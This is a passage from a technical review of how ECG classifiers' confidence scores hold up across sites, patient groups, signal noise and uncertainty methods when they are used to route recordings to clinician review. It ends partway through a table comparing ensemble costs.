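A router that uses the uncorrected scores at 2% prevalence accepts some results it should review and reviews some it could accept. With a threshold of 0.95, it should accept a report of atrial fibrillation only if the original score was about 0.999, but it accepts every report above 0.95. It could also safely accept "no atrial fibrillation" for any original score up to 0.72, but it sends everything between 0.05 and 0.95 to review. Most people in a screening programme are healthy, so these unnecessary reviews could make up much of the queue.

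The correction can change which recordings go to review first. The confidence of an atrial fibrillation report falls from 0.99 to 0.67, while the confidence of a "no atrial fibrillation" report rises from 0.80 to 0.995. However, the correction does not change how recordings rank by their atrial fibrillation score, so the AUC stays the same. If the AUC drops at a new site by more than chance would explain, something other than prevalence has changed.

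### What the formula assumes

The formula only works if the scores were calibrated at the source site. If only 80% of the predictions with a score of 0.90 were correct there, the corrected probability is 0.08 instead of 0.16. The clinic also has to know its own prevalence. If the prevalence is 4% rather than 2%, a calibrated score of 0.90 gives a corrected probability of 0.27 instead of 0.16.

The assumption that each diagnosis looks the same at both sites is harder to check, partly because "no atrial fibrillation" covers many kinds of patient. If the new site has more people with frequent early beats, more of its patients without atrial fibrillation will have irregular traces. If 2% of the patients without atrial fibrillation get a score of 0.90, compared with 1% at the source, the likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 4.5 and the corrected probability falls from 0.16 to 0.08, although the prevalence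 is still 2%.

Prevalence correction has worked well on at least one real ECG model. EchoNext-Mini, a network trained in New York, estimates from an ECG whether an ultrasound scan would show a heart abnormality. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 45,878 patients in Boston. The model gave an average probability of 0.40 for aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, although only 5.1% of the patients had it. The scores for all ten other individual conditions were also far too high.

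The network also gave overestimates on its New York test set, where the average score for aortic stenosis was 0.34 and the prevalence was 5.3%, so the move to Boston did not cause the problem. Otabor and colleagues multiplied the predicted odds of each condition by its prior odds in the training data, which is the formula above with a source prevalence of 50%. With a training prevalence of 5%, for example, a score of 0.40 becomes 0.03. This largely corrected the overestimates without any outcome data from Boston. The correction relies on the two cities having similar prevalences, which was not true of every condition. Leakage of the pulmonary valve was about four times as common in Boston (1.6%) as in New York (0.4%), so using New York's prevalence would make the Boston scores for it too low.

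The AUC for aortic stenosis also fell, from 0.859 in New York to 0.783 in Boston, which prevalence cannot explain.

*Artificial Intelligence Applied to Electrocardiograms Recorded in Sinus Rhythm* reviews models that detect or predict atrial fibrillation from ECGs with a normal rhythm. One model greatly overestimated the risk of future atrial fibrillation in a low-risk group, and resetting it to that group's baseline risk substantially improved its calibration. Few of the reviewed studies reported calibration curves.

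### When normal beats make up 99% of a recording

The change in prevalence is even larger for individual heartbeats. In *Transport What Shares the Conduction Pathway*, Kim (2026) trained a network on equal numbers of normal, supraventricular, ventricular and fusion beats so that it would learn the rare ones. In the first five minutes of real recordings, 88% of beats were normal in INCART, 89% in the MIT-BIH Supraventricular Database, 89% to 91% in the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database and 99% in Icentia11k, the chest-patch collection.

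Only 0.64% of the Icentia11k beats in Kim's test were supraventricular. If the balanced network assigns a beat a probability of 0.90 for supraventricular and 0.10 for normal, the formula reduces the 0.90 to about 0.06. In practice, 17% of the beats that the unadapted network classified as supraventricular were supraventricular.

Kim tried to correct for prevalence by estimating the mix of beat types from the unlabelled recording. The method corrects the classifier's scores using an initial estimate of the mix, averages the corrected scores to get a better estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. Kim measured performance by the average F1 for supraventricular and ventricular beats, where F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive reports that are correct. The correction raised this average from about 68% to 76% on INCART but lowered it from 34.5% to 29.6% on Icentia11k.

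The failure on Icentia11k shows how hard it is to estimate the prevalence of a rare class. Five minutes of recording contain about 300 beats, of which about two would be supraventricular at the average rate. In 87% of Kim's runs, the method estimated the share of supraventricular beats at less than one in a million, which practically prevents the network from reporting any. This happened even in two thirds of the runs in which the first five minutes contained such beats.

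Restoring the full class proportions of the training data also gave worse results than a smaller, fixed correction. The fully corrected probabilities may still have been accurate, because a network with accurate probabilities assigns most doubtful beats to the common class, which can lower F1 for the rare classes. Kim did not measure calibration, so the results are better evidence of which labels the network chose than of whether a router could trust its confidence.

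### Adapting to one patient's normal beats

Kim's own method deals with differences in how beats look between patients. The shape of a normal QRS complex depends on electrode position, chest build and how the heart muscle conducts. Supraventricular beats travel through the ventricles along the same pathway as normal beats, so the same personal differences should affect both. Ventricular beats start in the ventricular muscle and spread along a different path, so a network can learn little from a patient's normal beats about how that patient's ventricular beats will look.

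1. The network turns each beat into an 8-by-8 matrix that describes its shape. It compares this matrix with a typical one for each class, called a prototype, and adds a score based on the beat's timing.
2. In the first five minutes of a new recording, the method selects beats that are probably normal. They must not come early, the timing model must give them at least a 50% probability of being normal, and the method keeps the 80% that lie closest to the patient's average.
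3. It calculates a matrix $A$ that moves the source prototype for normal beats, $P_N$, to the average of the selected beats, $M_N$:

$$A P_N A^{\top} = M_N$$

4. It applies $A$ to the normal and supraventricular prototypes, leaves the ventricular and fusion prototypes where they are, and classifies the rest of the recording.

The method needs no labels from clinicians, and 96.5% to 99.9% of the selected beats were normal. On 973 Icentia11k recordings from 493 patients, it raised the average F1 from 34.5% to 48.7% and reduced false ventricular alarms from 41 to 13 an hour. But results got worse for 87 of the 451 patients whom Kim could compare, and even after adaptation, 77% of the beats reported as supraventricular were not supraventricular.

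On Icentia11k, the improvement came almost entirely from adapting to each patient. When Kim replaced each patient's matrix with one based on all the other patients, only 0.5 of the 14.1 points remained. On INCART, however, a shared matrix kept 72% of the gain. A new threshold for the whole clinic may therefore correct for some changes of site, but it cannot remove differences between patients within that clinic.

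The method also depends on a form of abstention. The network puts many borderline normal beats in the fusion class, which Kim suggests treating as "no alarm". When Kim prevented the network from using that class, the average F1 fell to 34.0%. If a clinic sent the beats in the fusion class to a reviewer, the reviewer would receive about 150 normal beats per hour of recording. If the clinic ignored them, it would miss the 3.5% of ventricular beats that the network also puts in that class.

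Kim is head of AI at HUINNO, a company in Seoul, but says the study was independent and did not evaluate any HUINNO products. The data are public, and Kim fixed the method before testing it once on Icentia11k. The results on the other databases are weaker evidence because Kim used those databases during development.

### When hospitals label the same trace differently

Public ECG collections use different sets of labels. *A large-scale multi-label 12-lead electrocardiogram database with standardized diagnostic statements* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with a collection of 25,770 recordings labelled in standard American wording. Gallego Vázquez (2022) points out that pooling collections also combines the disagreements of readers with different expertise, so pooling does not solve the problem.

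A change in labelling can look like a change in prevalence. In an invented example, two hospitals have the same set of 1,000 ECG traces: 100 clear cases of thickened heart muscle, 100 borderline cases and 800 others. The classifier's scores match the labels at hospital A, but the doctors at hospital B are stricter about borderline cases.

| Traces | Share labelled positive at A | Share labelled positive at B | A's score after prevalence correction |
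| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 98% | 98% | 0.97 |
| Borderline | 60% | 20% | 0.52 |
| Other | 1% | 1% | 0.007 |

The measured prevalence is 16.6% at A and 12.6% at B, so a developer might apply the formula. Doing so barely changes the borderline score, which should fall from 0.60 to 0.20, and makes the other scores, which were already right, slightly wrong.

Missing entries in a database can have a similar effect. In the Boston data, the field for the severity of aortic stenosis was empty in nearly nine out of ten scans, and by the usual convention an empty field counts as "no stenosis". Otabor and colleagues checked the underlying measurements and found 278 cases among these supposed negatives. These cases made up 0.7% of the negatives but about 12% of all patients with stenosis.

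### A German network on Chinese and American recordings

Comparisons between countries usually combine all of these changes. *Label-efficient cross-population transfer learning for electrocardiographic risk stratification* (Wang and Lu, 2026) trained a small network on 7,371 German recordings from PTB-XL and tested it on 4,574 recordings from the Chinese Chapman-Ningbo collection. The network's inputs were 38 measurements from each ECG, such as heart rate and wave heights. Four labels were common enough in both collections to compare.

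| Label | Prevalence, Germany | Prevalence, China | AUC, Germany | AUC, China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 48.7% | 11.0% | 0.868 | 0.819 |
| ST depression | 13.6% | 4.9% | 0.836 | 0.614 |
| T-wave inversion | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0.811 | 0.665 |
| Thickened left ventricle | 9.3% | 6.9% | 0.919 | 0.920 |

The average AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.754. It was 0.642 on the American MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, but that comparison covers different labels. The recorders also differed, so these drops cannot be attributed to the patients alone.

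If prevalence were the only difference, a score of 0.50 for T-wave inversion would have to be raised to 0.91 in China, while a score of 0.90 for a heart attack would have to be lowered to 0.04, because only 0.13% of the Chinese recordings have that label. A single adjustment for the whole network could not make both corrections. The drop in AUC for ST depression shows, however, that prevalence is not the only difference. The AUC for T-wave inversion in Germany is uncertain because it is based on 12 positive recordings.

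Labelling may explain part of the difference. Wang and Lu did not count a fast but otherwise regular rhythm as "normal", and the average heart rate was 114 beats a minute in the Chinese recordings compared with 80 in the German ones. They also kept recordings whose diagnoses matched none of their 13 labels, marking them negative for all 13. Their totals imply that at least 61% of the Chinese recordings have no positive label. No Chinese recording has atrial fibrillation. This is surprising for a collection built for arrhythmia research, and it suggests that the selection or translation of labels affected the apparent prevalence.

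Wang and Lu report an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.018 for a combined score covering seven diagnoses in China, but only after fitting new output layers on 1,596 local recordings and recalibrating on another 1,596. They give no calibration result for the original network, so the figure does not show that confidence scores from Germany remain valid in China. Only 93 of the 1,367 test recordings were positive, and 90 of those were for a thickened left ventricle. Giving every recording the same score of 0.068, the proportion of positives, would have produced an ECE of zero.

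### Two hospitals where little changed

A classifier can move to another hospital without a large loss in performance. Kalmady, Salimi and colleagues (2024), in *Development and validation of machine learning algorithms based on electrocardiograms*, studied 1.6 million ECGs from 14 hospitals in Alberta, Canada. For each of the two largest hospitals, they trained a network for 15 diagnoses on ECGs from the other hospitals and tested it on the one left out. Compared with the main test, the average AUC rose by 1.38 percentage points at one hospital and fell by 1.34 at the other.

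The Alberta hospitals belonged to one public health system, used ECG machines from one manufacturer and took their labels from the same kind of administrative codes. The result is good evidence that a change of hospital can be harmless when equipment and record-keeping stay the same. However, only large specialist hospitals were held out for testing, and the test measured AUC, so it does not show how a model would perform at a small rural clinic or with a fixed threshold. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) cites several studies in which ordinary cross-validation overestimated performance on a new data source.

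Even within these hospitals, prevalence can depend on which recordings a clinic sends to the classifier. Atrial fibrillation was present in 11.5% of first ECGs from a hospital visit but in 19.0% of all ECGs, because sicker patients have more ECGs. On first ECGs, 39% of the network's reports of atrial fibrillation were correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, that share would be 53% at 19.0% prevalence and 9% in a screening programme with 2% prevalence.

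### Calibration by age and sex, and the gap for children

Overall calibration can hide differences between groups of patients. One way to look for them is the calibration slope $b$, which an evaluator estimates by fitting

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a + b\,\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability and $P$ the observed one. A slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too cautious.

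Wang and Lu calculated slopes for their recalibrated Chinese score:

| Group | Positive recordings | AUC | Calibration slope | Sensitivity at a threshold of 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50 | 32 | 0.825 | 0.83 | 50% |
| 50 to 64 | 19 | 0.863 | 1.34 | 63% |
| 65 and over | 41 | 0.708 | 0.48 | 49% |
| Men | 61 | 0.817 | 0.97 | 61% |
| Women | 31 | 0.738 | 0.44 | 35% |

If $a$ were zero, a score of 0.90 would correspond to a probability of 0.89 for men but 0.72 for women. A threshold of 0.10 missed 24 of the 61 positive men and 20 of the 31 positive women. The slopes are imprecise because the groups are small, but statistical tests suggest that the differences by age and sex are not just chance. A router with a single threshold could have an acceptable average error while making many more mistakes in older patients or women.

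The ECG differs between the sexes. *Electrocardiographic sex index* describes a network that predicted patients' recorded sex with an AUC of 0.947, and 0.916 on external data. This difference does not necessarily make a diagnostic classifier less accurate for either sex. In Alberta, the AUC for most diagnoses was similar in men and women, but for ventricular tachycardia it was 0.851 in men and 0.787 in women.

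Older patients often have several heart problems at once. *Wearable Single-Lead ECG Detects Fine-Grained Structural Heart Disease Through Echo-Report Supervision* (2026) reports that performance declined with age for most conditions, and suggests that slow conduction and atrial fibrillation hide subtler signs of disease. The AUC for detecting a widened aorta was 0.823 in people under 50 and 0.617 in those aged 50 to 64.

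Results by ancestry are mixed. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and ECG*, a model for weak pumping of the heart kept a high AUC in every ethnic group in a test of almost 100,000 patients, but a model for heart failure was less accurate in young Black women. Another review, *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, notes that networks can distinguish the ECGs of healthy Black and White participants, and the differences seem to be largely non-genetic. These results concern how well models separate classes, so they do not show whether a confidence score of 0.95 is equally reliable in each group.

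Test results that include patients with pacemakers or implanted defibrillators can overstate how well a classifier works for other patients. When Kalmady and colleagues excluded these patients, who made up about 1.5% of those in their test, the AUC for ventricular tachycardia fell by 3.2 points. The network may partly recognise the device, which doctors often implant because of a dangerous rhythm. If so, that clue would be missing in patients who have the rhythm but no device yet.

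The Alberta and Boston studies both excluded everyone under 18, so their results do not show whether a threshold set on adults is safe for children. Children's hearts beat faster, and inverted T waves in the right-sided chest leads are normal in a child but can be a sign of disease in an adult. A children's clinic would need to test the classifier on its own patients' ECGs before accepting any of its answers without review.

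## Noise and poor signal quality

A shiver, a turn in bed or a loose electrode can make a recording unreliable within seconds, even when the patient and the recorder stay the same. A confidence threshold that works on one ten-second recording may therefore fail on the next one from the same person.

### The common kinds of noise

| Noise | Usual cause | Appearance on the trace | Possible effect |
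| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline wander | Breathing, body movement | The whole trace drifts slowly up and down | Distorts the ST segment |
| Mains interference | Nearby electrical wiring | A regular ripple at 50 or 60 Hz | Hides small waves |
| Muscle noise | Tense or shivering muscles | Fast, irregular jitter | Hides P waves |
| Electrode motion | An electrode that shifts on the skin | Sudden bumps and spikes | Looks like extra heartbeats |
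| Loss of contact | An electrode that comes off | A flat line or wild swings | Removes the signal |

Filters can remove much of the slow drift and the mains ripple, because each occupies a narrow range of frequencies. According to PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database*, a collection of recorded noise that researchers add to clean ECGs, electrode motion is generally the most troublesome kind of noise, because it can mimic early beats and simple filters cannot easily remove it.

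The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the ECG with the power of the noise, in decibels (dB):

$$\text{SNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{P_{\text{signal}}}{P_{\text{noise}}}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, the ECG and the noise are equally strong. At 6 dB, the ECG has four times the power of the noise and its waves are about twice as high. At −6 dB, the noise is about twice as high as the ECG. *Atrial Fibrillation Detection with Arbitrary Leads via a Codebook-Based Reconstruction-Classification Framework* (2026) takes 10 dB as typical of muscle noise in portable recordings.

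An average SNR can hide a short burst of noise. If a ten-second recording has an SNR of 10 dB but all the noise falls within one second, the noise in that second is as strong as the ECG.

### Noise that lowers confidence and noise that does not

Suppose a router has a confidence threshold of 0.95, and muscle noise hides the P waves in a healthy person's ECG. The regular rhythm still suggests "normal", but without visible P waves the classifier's confidence drops from 0.98 to 0.60, so the router correctly sends the recording on.

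A slipping electrode can produce a wide spike shortly before the next heartbeat is due. The spike resembles an early ventricular beat, so the classifier may report one with a confidence of 0.98. The router would then accept the report without sending it to a clinician, and the patient would get a false diagnosis.

Li and colleagues tested something close to this second case by inserting false heartbeat positions into wide gaps between real beats and giving them to DeepArrhythmia. The system labelled 52.0% of the false beats ventricular, 11.4% supraventricular and 34.6% normal. The false positions also lowered the F1 for real supraventricular beats by 0.30, because they changed the apparent timing of the rhythm. Li and colleagues did not report how confident the system was in these labels, so it is unclear how many a router would have accepted.

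Noise can also hide a disease without making the classifier less confident. The clearest evidence comes from pulse waves, which a wristband measures with light, rather than from ECGs. Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, added simulated artefacts to simulated 25-second pulse signals. They compared two detectors, a network that reads the raw signal and one that uses measurements of rhythm and signal quality. An uncertainty test flagged any signal to which it did not assign exactly one label.

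| | Raw-signal network | Measurement-based detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity, clean signals | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Sensitivity, 12 seconds of device displacement | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Flagged as uncertain, clean signals | 3% | 7% |
| Flagged as uncertain, 12 seconds of device displacement | 6% | 34% |

Half of the test signals had atrial fibrillation, and the raw-signal network missed 60% of these. Even if every signal it flagged had been one of these misses, about 48% of the signals with atrial fibrillation would have been misclassified without a flag. The other detector made fewer errors and flagged far more signals. Sološenko and colleagues suggest that its signal-quality input may explain why its errors increased gradually as the artefacts got longer.

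### DeepArrhythmia's noise test

Li and colleagues argue that DeepArrhythmia's router "fails safe" in noise, because noise lowers confidence and the router then sends more segments for extra measurements. Their noise test does not check this, because it used the model that always receives the extra measurements and so involved no routing decisions. They also report no confidence scores from the test.

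Li and colleagues used 400 MIT-BIH segments with 5,374 beats, chosen to include many abnormal beats. They added either slow baseline wander or Gaussian noise, which is random jitter across all frequencies.

| SNR | Micro-F1, Gaussian noise | Macro-F1, Gaussian noise | Micro-F1, baseline wander | Macro-F1, baseline wander |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.848 | 0.561 |
| 24 dB | 0.846 | 0.553 | 0.848 | 0.563 |
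| 18 dB | 0.849 | 0.564 | 0.847 | 0.557 |
| 12 dB | 0.841 | 0.541 | 0.844 | 0.548 |
| 6 dB | 0.820 | 0.487 | 0.843 | 0.541 |

Baseline wander did little harm, as expected for a system that filters out slow drift before classification. Gaussian noise at 6 dB mainly affected the abnormal beats. The F1 for ventricular beats fell from 0.848 to 0.755, while that for normal beats fell from 0.916 to 0.899.

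These results show that the model tolerates moderate noise when it is given the correct heartbeat positions. Li and colleagues kept the beat positions and the intervals between beats at their values from the clean signal, to separate the effect of a poor signal from that of a failing peak detector, but in a clinic the two usually occur together. They also did not test electrode motion, and they stopped at 6 dB, whereas the standard noisy recordings in PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database 1.0.0* go down to −6 dB.

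Even if noise reliably lowered confidence, sending the segment on for further analysis might not help, because DeepArrhythmia's tools take their extra measurements from the same noisy trace.

### Readable traces and correct labels

A quality check, run before classification, estimates whether the trace can be read, whereas the classifier's confidence estimates whether its label is right. The classifier can mislabel a clean trace that shows a disease absent from the training data, and it can still label a noisy trace correctly if the irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation is visible.

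*Robust and Generalizable Atrial Fibrillation Detection from ECG Using Time-Frequency Fusion and Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) traces its misclassified recordings to three causes: noise that left too few recognisable heartbeats, incorrect database labels, and brief irregularities that the model missed. A quality check could catch only the errors caused by noise.

The signal quality a trace needs also depends on the diagnosis. The Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB), a collection of single-lead recordings from daily life, has three quality grades. In the best grade, the shape of each wave is clear. In the middle grade, the QRS complexes are reliable but finer details are not, and the worst grade is unsuitable for analysis. A middle-grade trace may be good enough to measure heart rate but not to look for ST-segment changes.

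### A filter before the classifier

*Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) compared a filter of this kind with uncertainty scores from the classifier for a wearable patch, where battery life limits computation. The main filter, Deep SVDD, is a small network trained to place acceptable recordings close to a fixed point. It rejects recordings that land too far from that point.

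The filter runs on every recording, but the classifier runs only on those it accepts. If the filter uses energy $E_f$, one run of the classifier uses $E_c$ and the filter rejects a share $r$, the average energy per recording is

$$E_f + (1-r)E_c$$

The two alternatives were repeated dropout and an ensemble of separately trained classifiers. Both use $K E_c$ for $K$ runs, no matter how many recordings they reject, because they need all the runs to calculate the uncertainty.

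Ibrahim and colleagues first tested five filters on natural noise from BUT QDB. All five separated unusable ten-second windows from usable ones with AUCs from 0.970 to 0.990, and the best used less than 0.1 millijoules per window. Deep SVDD was much weaker at detecting diseases missing from its training data, with AUCs from 0.66 to 0.78. The comparison is rough because the two tasks used different datasets and numbers of leads, but it suggests that a filter that recognises noise well may not recognise an unfamiliar disease.

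The disease test also had energy limits. One published ECG patch uses 1 milliwatt in total, or 10 mJ every ten seconds. The table shows the best average AUC over four missing diseases at each limit, on an ordinary processor.

| Energy limit per recording | Deep SVDD | Ensemble | Repeated dropout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 mJ | 0.689 | None within limit | None within limit |
| 10 mJ | 0.718 | 0.690 | None within limit |
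| 100 mJ | 0.721 | 0.699 | 0.703 |

On a processor designed for neural networks, dropout also stayed within 10 mJ and did about as well as the filter (0.703 versus 0.700).

In the full comparison, which included classification, Ibrahim and colleagues left one disease out of the training data and added electrode-motion noise to about 16.5% of the PTB-XL test recordings. They counted a decision as correct if the system rejected a recording with noise or the missing disease, or if it accepted any other recording and got all four diagnostic labels right. The table shows the share of correct decisions and the energy per recording on the ordinary processor.

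| Missing disease | Filter and classifier | Repeated dropout | Ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thickened heart muscle | 65.0%, 7.0 mJ | 60.1%, 52.5 mJ | 63.0%, 17.5 mJ |
| Conduction disturbance | 65.1%, 6.8 mJ | 60.9%, 52.5 mJ | 63.3%, 17.5 mJ |
| ST or T-wave change | 61.6%, 5.4 mJ | 62.8%, 52.5 mJ | 62.4%, 8.8 mJ |
| Heart attack | 62.6%, 1.9 mJ | 62.5%, 52.5 mJ | 61.6%, 8.8 mJ |

The filter raised the share of correct decisions by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points over the same classifier without rejection. Its accuracy is close to that of the other methods, so its advantage over them is mostly lower energy use. But it doesn't save energy compared with classifying everything, because a single run of this small classifier takes only about 1.75 mJ.

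These figures are optimistic because Ibrahim and colleagues chose each method's rejection rate by looking at the test results, which a clinic cannot do. They call for a test with thresholds set in advance. They also left out methods that estimate uncertainty in a single run, which might use less energy than dropout or ensembles. Two of the four researchers work for NXP, which makes the chip.

At its best settings, the filter rejected 22% to 35% of recordings, which would be a problem in practice. A patch that analyses a recording every ten seconds produces 8,640 a day, and with the same mix of recordings the filter would reject about 1,900 to 3,000 of them. The filter also doesn't distinguish between a noisy trace and an unfamiliar disease when it rejects a recording, so the clinic does not know whether to repeat the recording or ask a cardiologist.

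### Repairing the trace and estimating the damage

Another approach is to remove the noise and then estimate how well the repair worked. Kamel and Nadeem (2026), in *TrustFlow-ECG*, do this for ten-second, single-lead windows:

1. One network turns the noisy trace into a restored one.
2. A second network receives the noisy trace, the restored trace and the difference between them, and predicts a risk score for the window.
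3. A correction fitted on validation data adjusts the predicted risk to match the errors observed there.
4. The system rejects the windows with the highest risk.

During training the clean trace is available, so Kamel and Nadeem can calculate the true risk:

$$r = \text{RMSE} + 0.5\,D + 0.1\,(1 - F_1) + 0.01\,\min(e_{\text{HR}}, 30)$$

RMSE is the typical distance between the restored and clean traces, and $D$ is the average difference in how much they change from one sample to the next. $F_1$ measures how well their heartbeats match, and $e_{\text{HR}}$ is the error in heart rate, in beats per minute.

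The system was tested on 4,000 MIT-BIH windows with noise added at 0 to 20 dB and then, without retraining, on 9,675 PTB-XL windows with the same kinds of noise.

| | MIT-BIH | PTB-XL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rank correlation of predicted and true risk | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| AUC for detecting failed restorations | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| RMSE, all windows | 0.185 | 0.286 |
| RMSE, best 80% by predicted risk | 0.135 | 0.244 |
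| Heart-rate error, all windows | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Heart-rate error, best 80% by predicted risk | 4.9 | 9.3 |

The risk score still ranked windows fairly well on PTB-XL, but rejecting the worst fifth reduced the RMSE by 15%, compared with 27% on MIT-BIH. The correction in the third step reduced the average gap between predicted and observed risk from 0.039 to 0.010 on MIT-BIH, but Kamel and Nadeem give no such figure for PTB-XL. They also rejected a fixed share of windows in each collection, so the test does not show whether a fixed risk threshold would transfer.

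The amount of noise predicted the damage poorly. Ranking windows by their true SNR gave a correlation of only 0.46 with the true risk. Using the restored trace alone gave 0.32, while using the noisy trace alone gave 0.75. A reviewer who sees only the restored trace may therefore have little sign that it is wrong, so a router should send the original with it.

A diagnosis from the restored trace may be wrong even when the risk score is low. P waves are small, so a restoration that adds false ones to a trace with atrial fibrillation might barely change the RMSE or the heart rate. A classifier could then classify the rhythm as normal with high confidence.

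### What added noise leaves out

DeepArrhythmia's noise test, the TrustFlow-ECG results and the full comparison by Ibrahim and colleagues all use clean ECGs with artificial or recorded noise added. Researchers therefore know the right answer for every noisy trace, which is usually not the case with naturally noisy recordings.

However, the added noise has little variety. PhysioNet's noise collection consists of three half-hour recordings, one each of baseline wander, muscle noise and electrode motion, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Multi-view Arrhythmia Classification from ECG* (2025), which also uses them. Ibrahim and colleagues took their electrode-motion noise from this collection and repeated its two channels across all twelve leads. Kamel and Nadeem also used the collection, so the two studies share much of their noise.

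Adding noise also leaves the complete ECG underneath, whereas a detached electrode removes the signal. In daily life, the movement that disturbs an electrode may also raise the heart rate. None of these tests measured how many wrong answers pass a fixed confidence threshold when the ECGs are naturally noisy.

### When a clinician cannot read the trace either

In *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels*, a 2022 study from a hospital in Kingston, Canada, Chen, Javadi and colleagues asked critical care physicians to label the rhythm in one ten-second ECG segment from each of 984 intensive-care patients. The physicians declined to label 87 segments, 85 of them because of natural noise.

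A physician marked 263 segments as noisy, but at least 176 of them were still readable enough to receive a rhythm label. A filter that rejects every noisy segment would discard many useful ones. Chen and colleagues also found more noise in segments with atrial fibrillation than in those with a normal rhythm, so such a filter would remove a larger share of the patients the system is meant to find.

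The networks in the study were more uncertain on noisy segments, as routing requires, but they were also less well calibrated. The ECE ranged from 0.05 to 0.16 over all segments with a normal rhythm or atrial fibrillation, and from 0.16 to 0.28 on noisy ones. A confidence threshold set on mostly clean recordings could therefore accept more errors when noise increases.

Sending clinicians unreadable traces wastes their time. At the same rate as in Kingston, about 86 of 1,000 segments would be unreadable. A router that sent 200 segments for review, including all 86, would fill 43% of the queue with unreadable traces.

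Repeating a noisy recording is often the better option. A handheld device can prompt the user to record again while they are still holding it, and a bedside monitor can wait for the next clean ten seconds. Lim and colleagues describe defibrillators that already do something similar. When the device detects a shockable rhythm during chest compressions, it pauses the compressions and checks the rhythm on a cleaner ECG.

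A repeat recording can fail for the same reason as the first, such as a loose electrode. It can also miss a short episode of atrial fibrillation that ends before the signal is clean. The clinic therefore needs a limit on repeats, after which someone replaces the electrodes or orders a different test.

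## Uncertainty estimates in place of the classifier's own confidence

A quality check can stop a trace that is too noisy to read, but a clean trace from an unfamiliar recorder will pass. The classifier may then mislabel it with a confidence of 0.98. That score comes from a single set of learned weights. A second network, trained on the same recordings from a different random start, might give the same trace a confidence of 0.60. Some uncertainty estimates measure this spread between networks, and others measure how far a trace lies from the training data. A router can use either kind instead of the classifier's confidence score.

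### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble averages the probabilities that several separately trained networks give for each recording. Monte Carlo dropout, which Zhang and colleagues used for their router, averages the probabilities from repeated runs of one network. The calculations that follow are the same for both, so "member" means either one network or one run.

The simplest confidence score for an ensemble is the largest class probability after averaging across its members. This score is never higher than the members' average confidence, and it is often lower than a single member's. If two members give the same label 0.99 and 0.85, the average is 0.92, so with a threshold of 0.95 the ensemble sends on a recording that the first member alone would have accepted. A threshold set for one network therefore needs resetting for an ensemble, even if the clinic stays the same.

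A second score is the predictive entropy, $H(\bar p)$, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities $\bar p$. A third is the mutual information, which subtracts the average entropy of the $M$ individual members:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Mutual information is high when ensemble members make confident predictions that conflict. In this example, two members each estimate the probability of atrial fibrillation for three recordings.

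| Recording | Member 1 | Member 2 | Average | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0 |

On recording A, each member has an entropy of 0.69, so nothing remains after the subtraction. On recording B, each member has an entropy of only 0.056, which leaves 0.693 − 0.056 = 0.637. Both members' outputs suggest that the trace in A is ambiguous, while B may be a kind of trace that the training data did not cover.

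A router that used only mutual information would accept recording A, although its label is no better than chance. A router that used predictive entropy would send both A and B on, but with two labels this is equivalent to setting a threshold on the averaged probability. Mutual information might still help the router decide to request a repeat recording for A and send B to a clinician, although de Jong and colleagues concluded that current methods cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

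Recording C shows how all of these scores can fail. If the patient does not have atrial fibrillation, both members are wrong and none of the scores reveals the error. If five members each made errors independently on a tenth of recordings, all five would be wrong about once in 100,000 recordings. But members trained on the same recordings learn from the same mislabelled examples, and the same kinds of patient are missing from their training data. They also share the software that prepares the signal, so if it assumes the wrong sampling rate, every member receives the same distorted trace and may report the same false rhythm.

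### What the members cost

A deep ensemble of four networks needs four times the training, memory and computing of a single network. Dropout trains and stores only one network but still needs a full run for each member of the ensemble. Two newer designs share parts of the network between members. *Uncertainty estimation of deep learning models for atrial fibrillation detection* (Rahman, Rivolta and colleagues, 2026) compared these designs with other methods on ECGs from Holter recorders.

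A batch ensemble keeps one shared table of weights $W$ for each layer and gives each member two short lists of numbers, $r_m$ and $s_m$, which rescale the table's rows and columns:

$$W_m = W \odot (r_m s_m^{\top})$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. A layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs has 8,192 weights. Four separate copies would have 32,768, while a batch ensemble with four members has 8,960, which is the 8,192 shared weights plus 192 for each member.

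A packed ensemble divides each layer into groups that do not exchange information, so one network contains several smaller ones that all run at once. For example, dividing a layer with 128 inputs, 64 outputs and 8,192 weights into four groups gives four blocks of 32 inputs and 16 outputs, with 2,048 weights in total. Each member then has 512 weights in that layer, a sixteenth of the original number.

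Rahman and colleagues measured the time for a ten-second segment on a data-centre graphics processor, using four members for each method.

| Method | Weights | Time per segment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dropout | 1.00 million | 133 microseconds |
| Deep ensemble | 1.00 million | 133 microseconds |
| Batch ensemble | 0.26 million | 95 microseconds |
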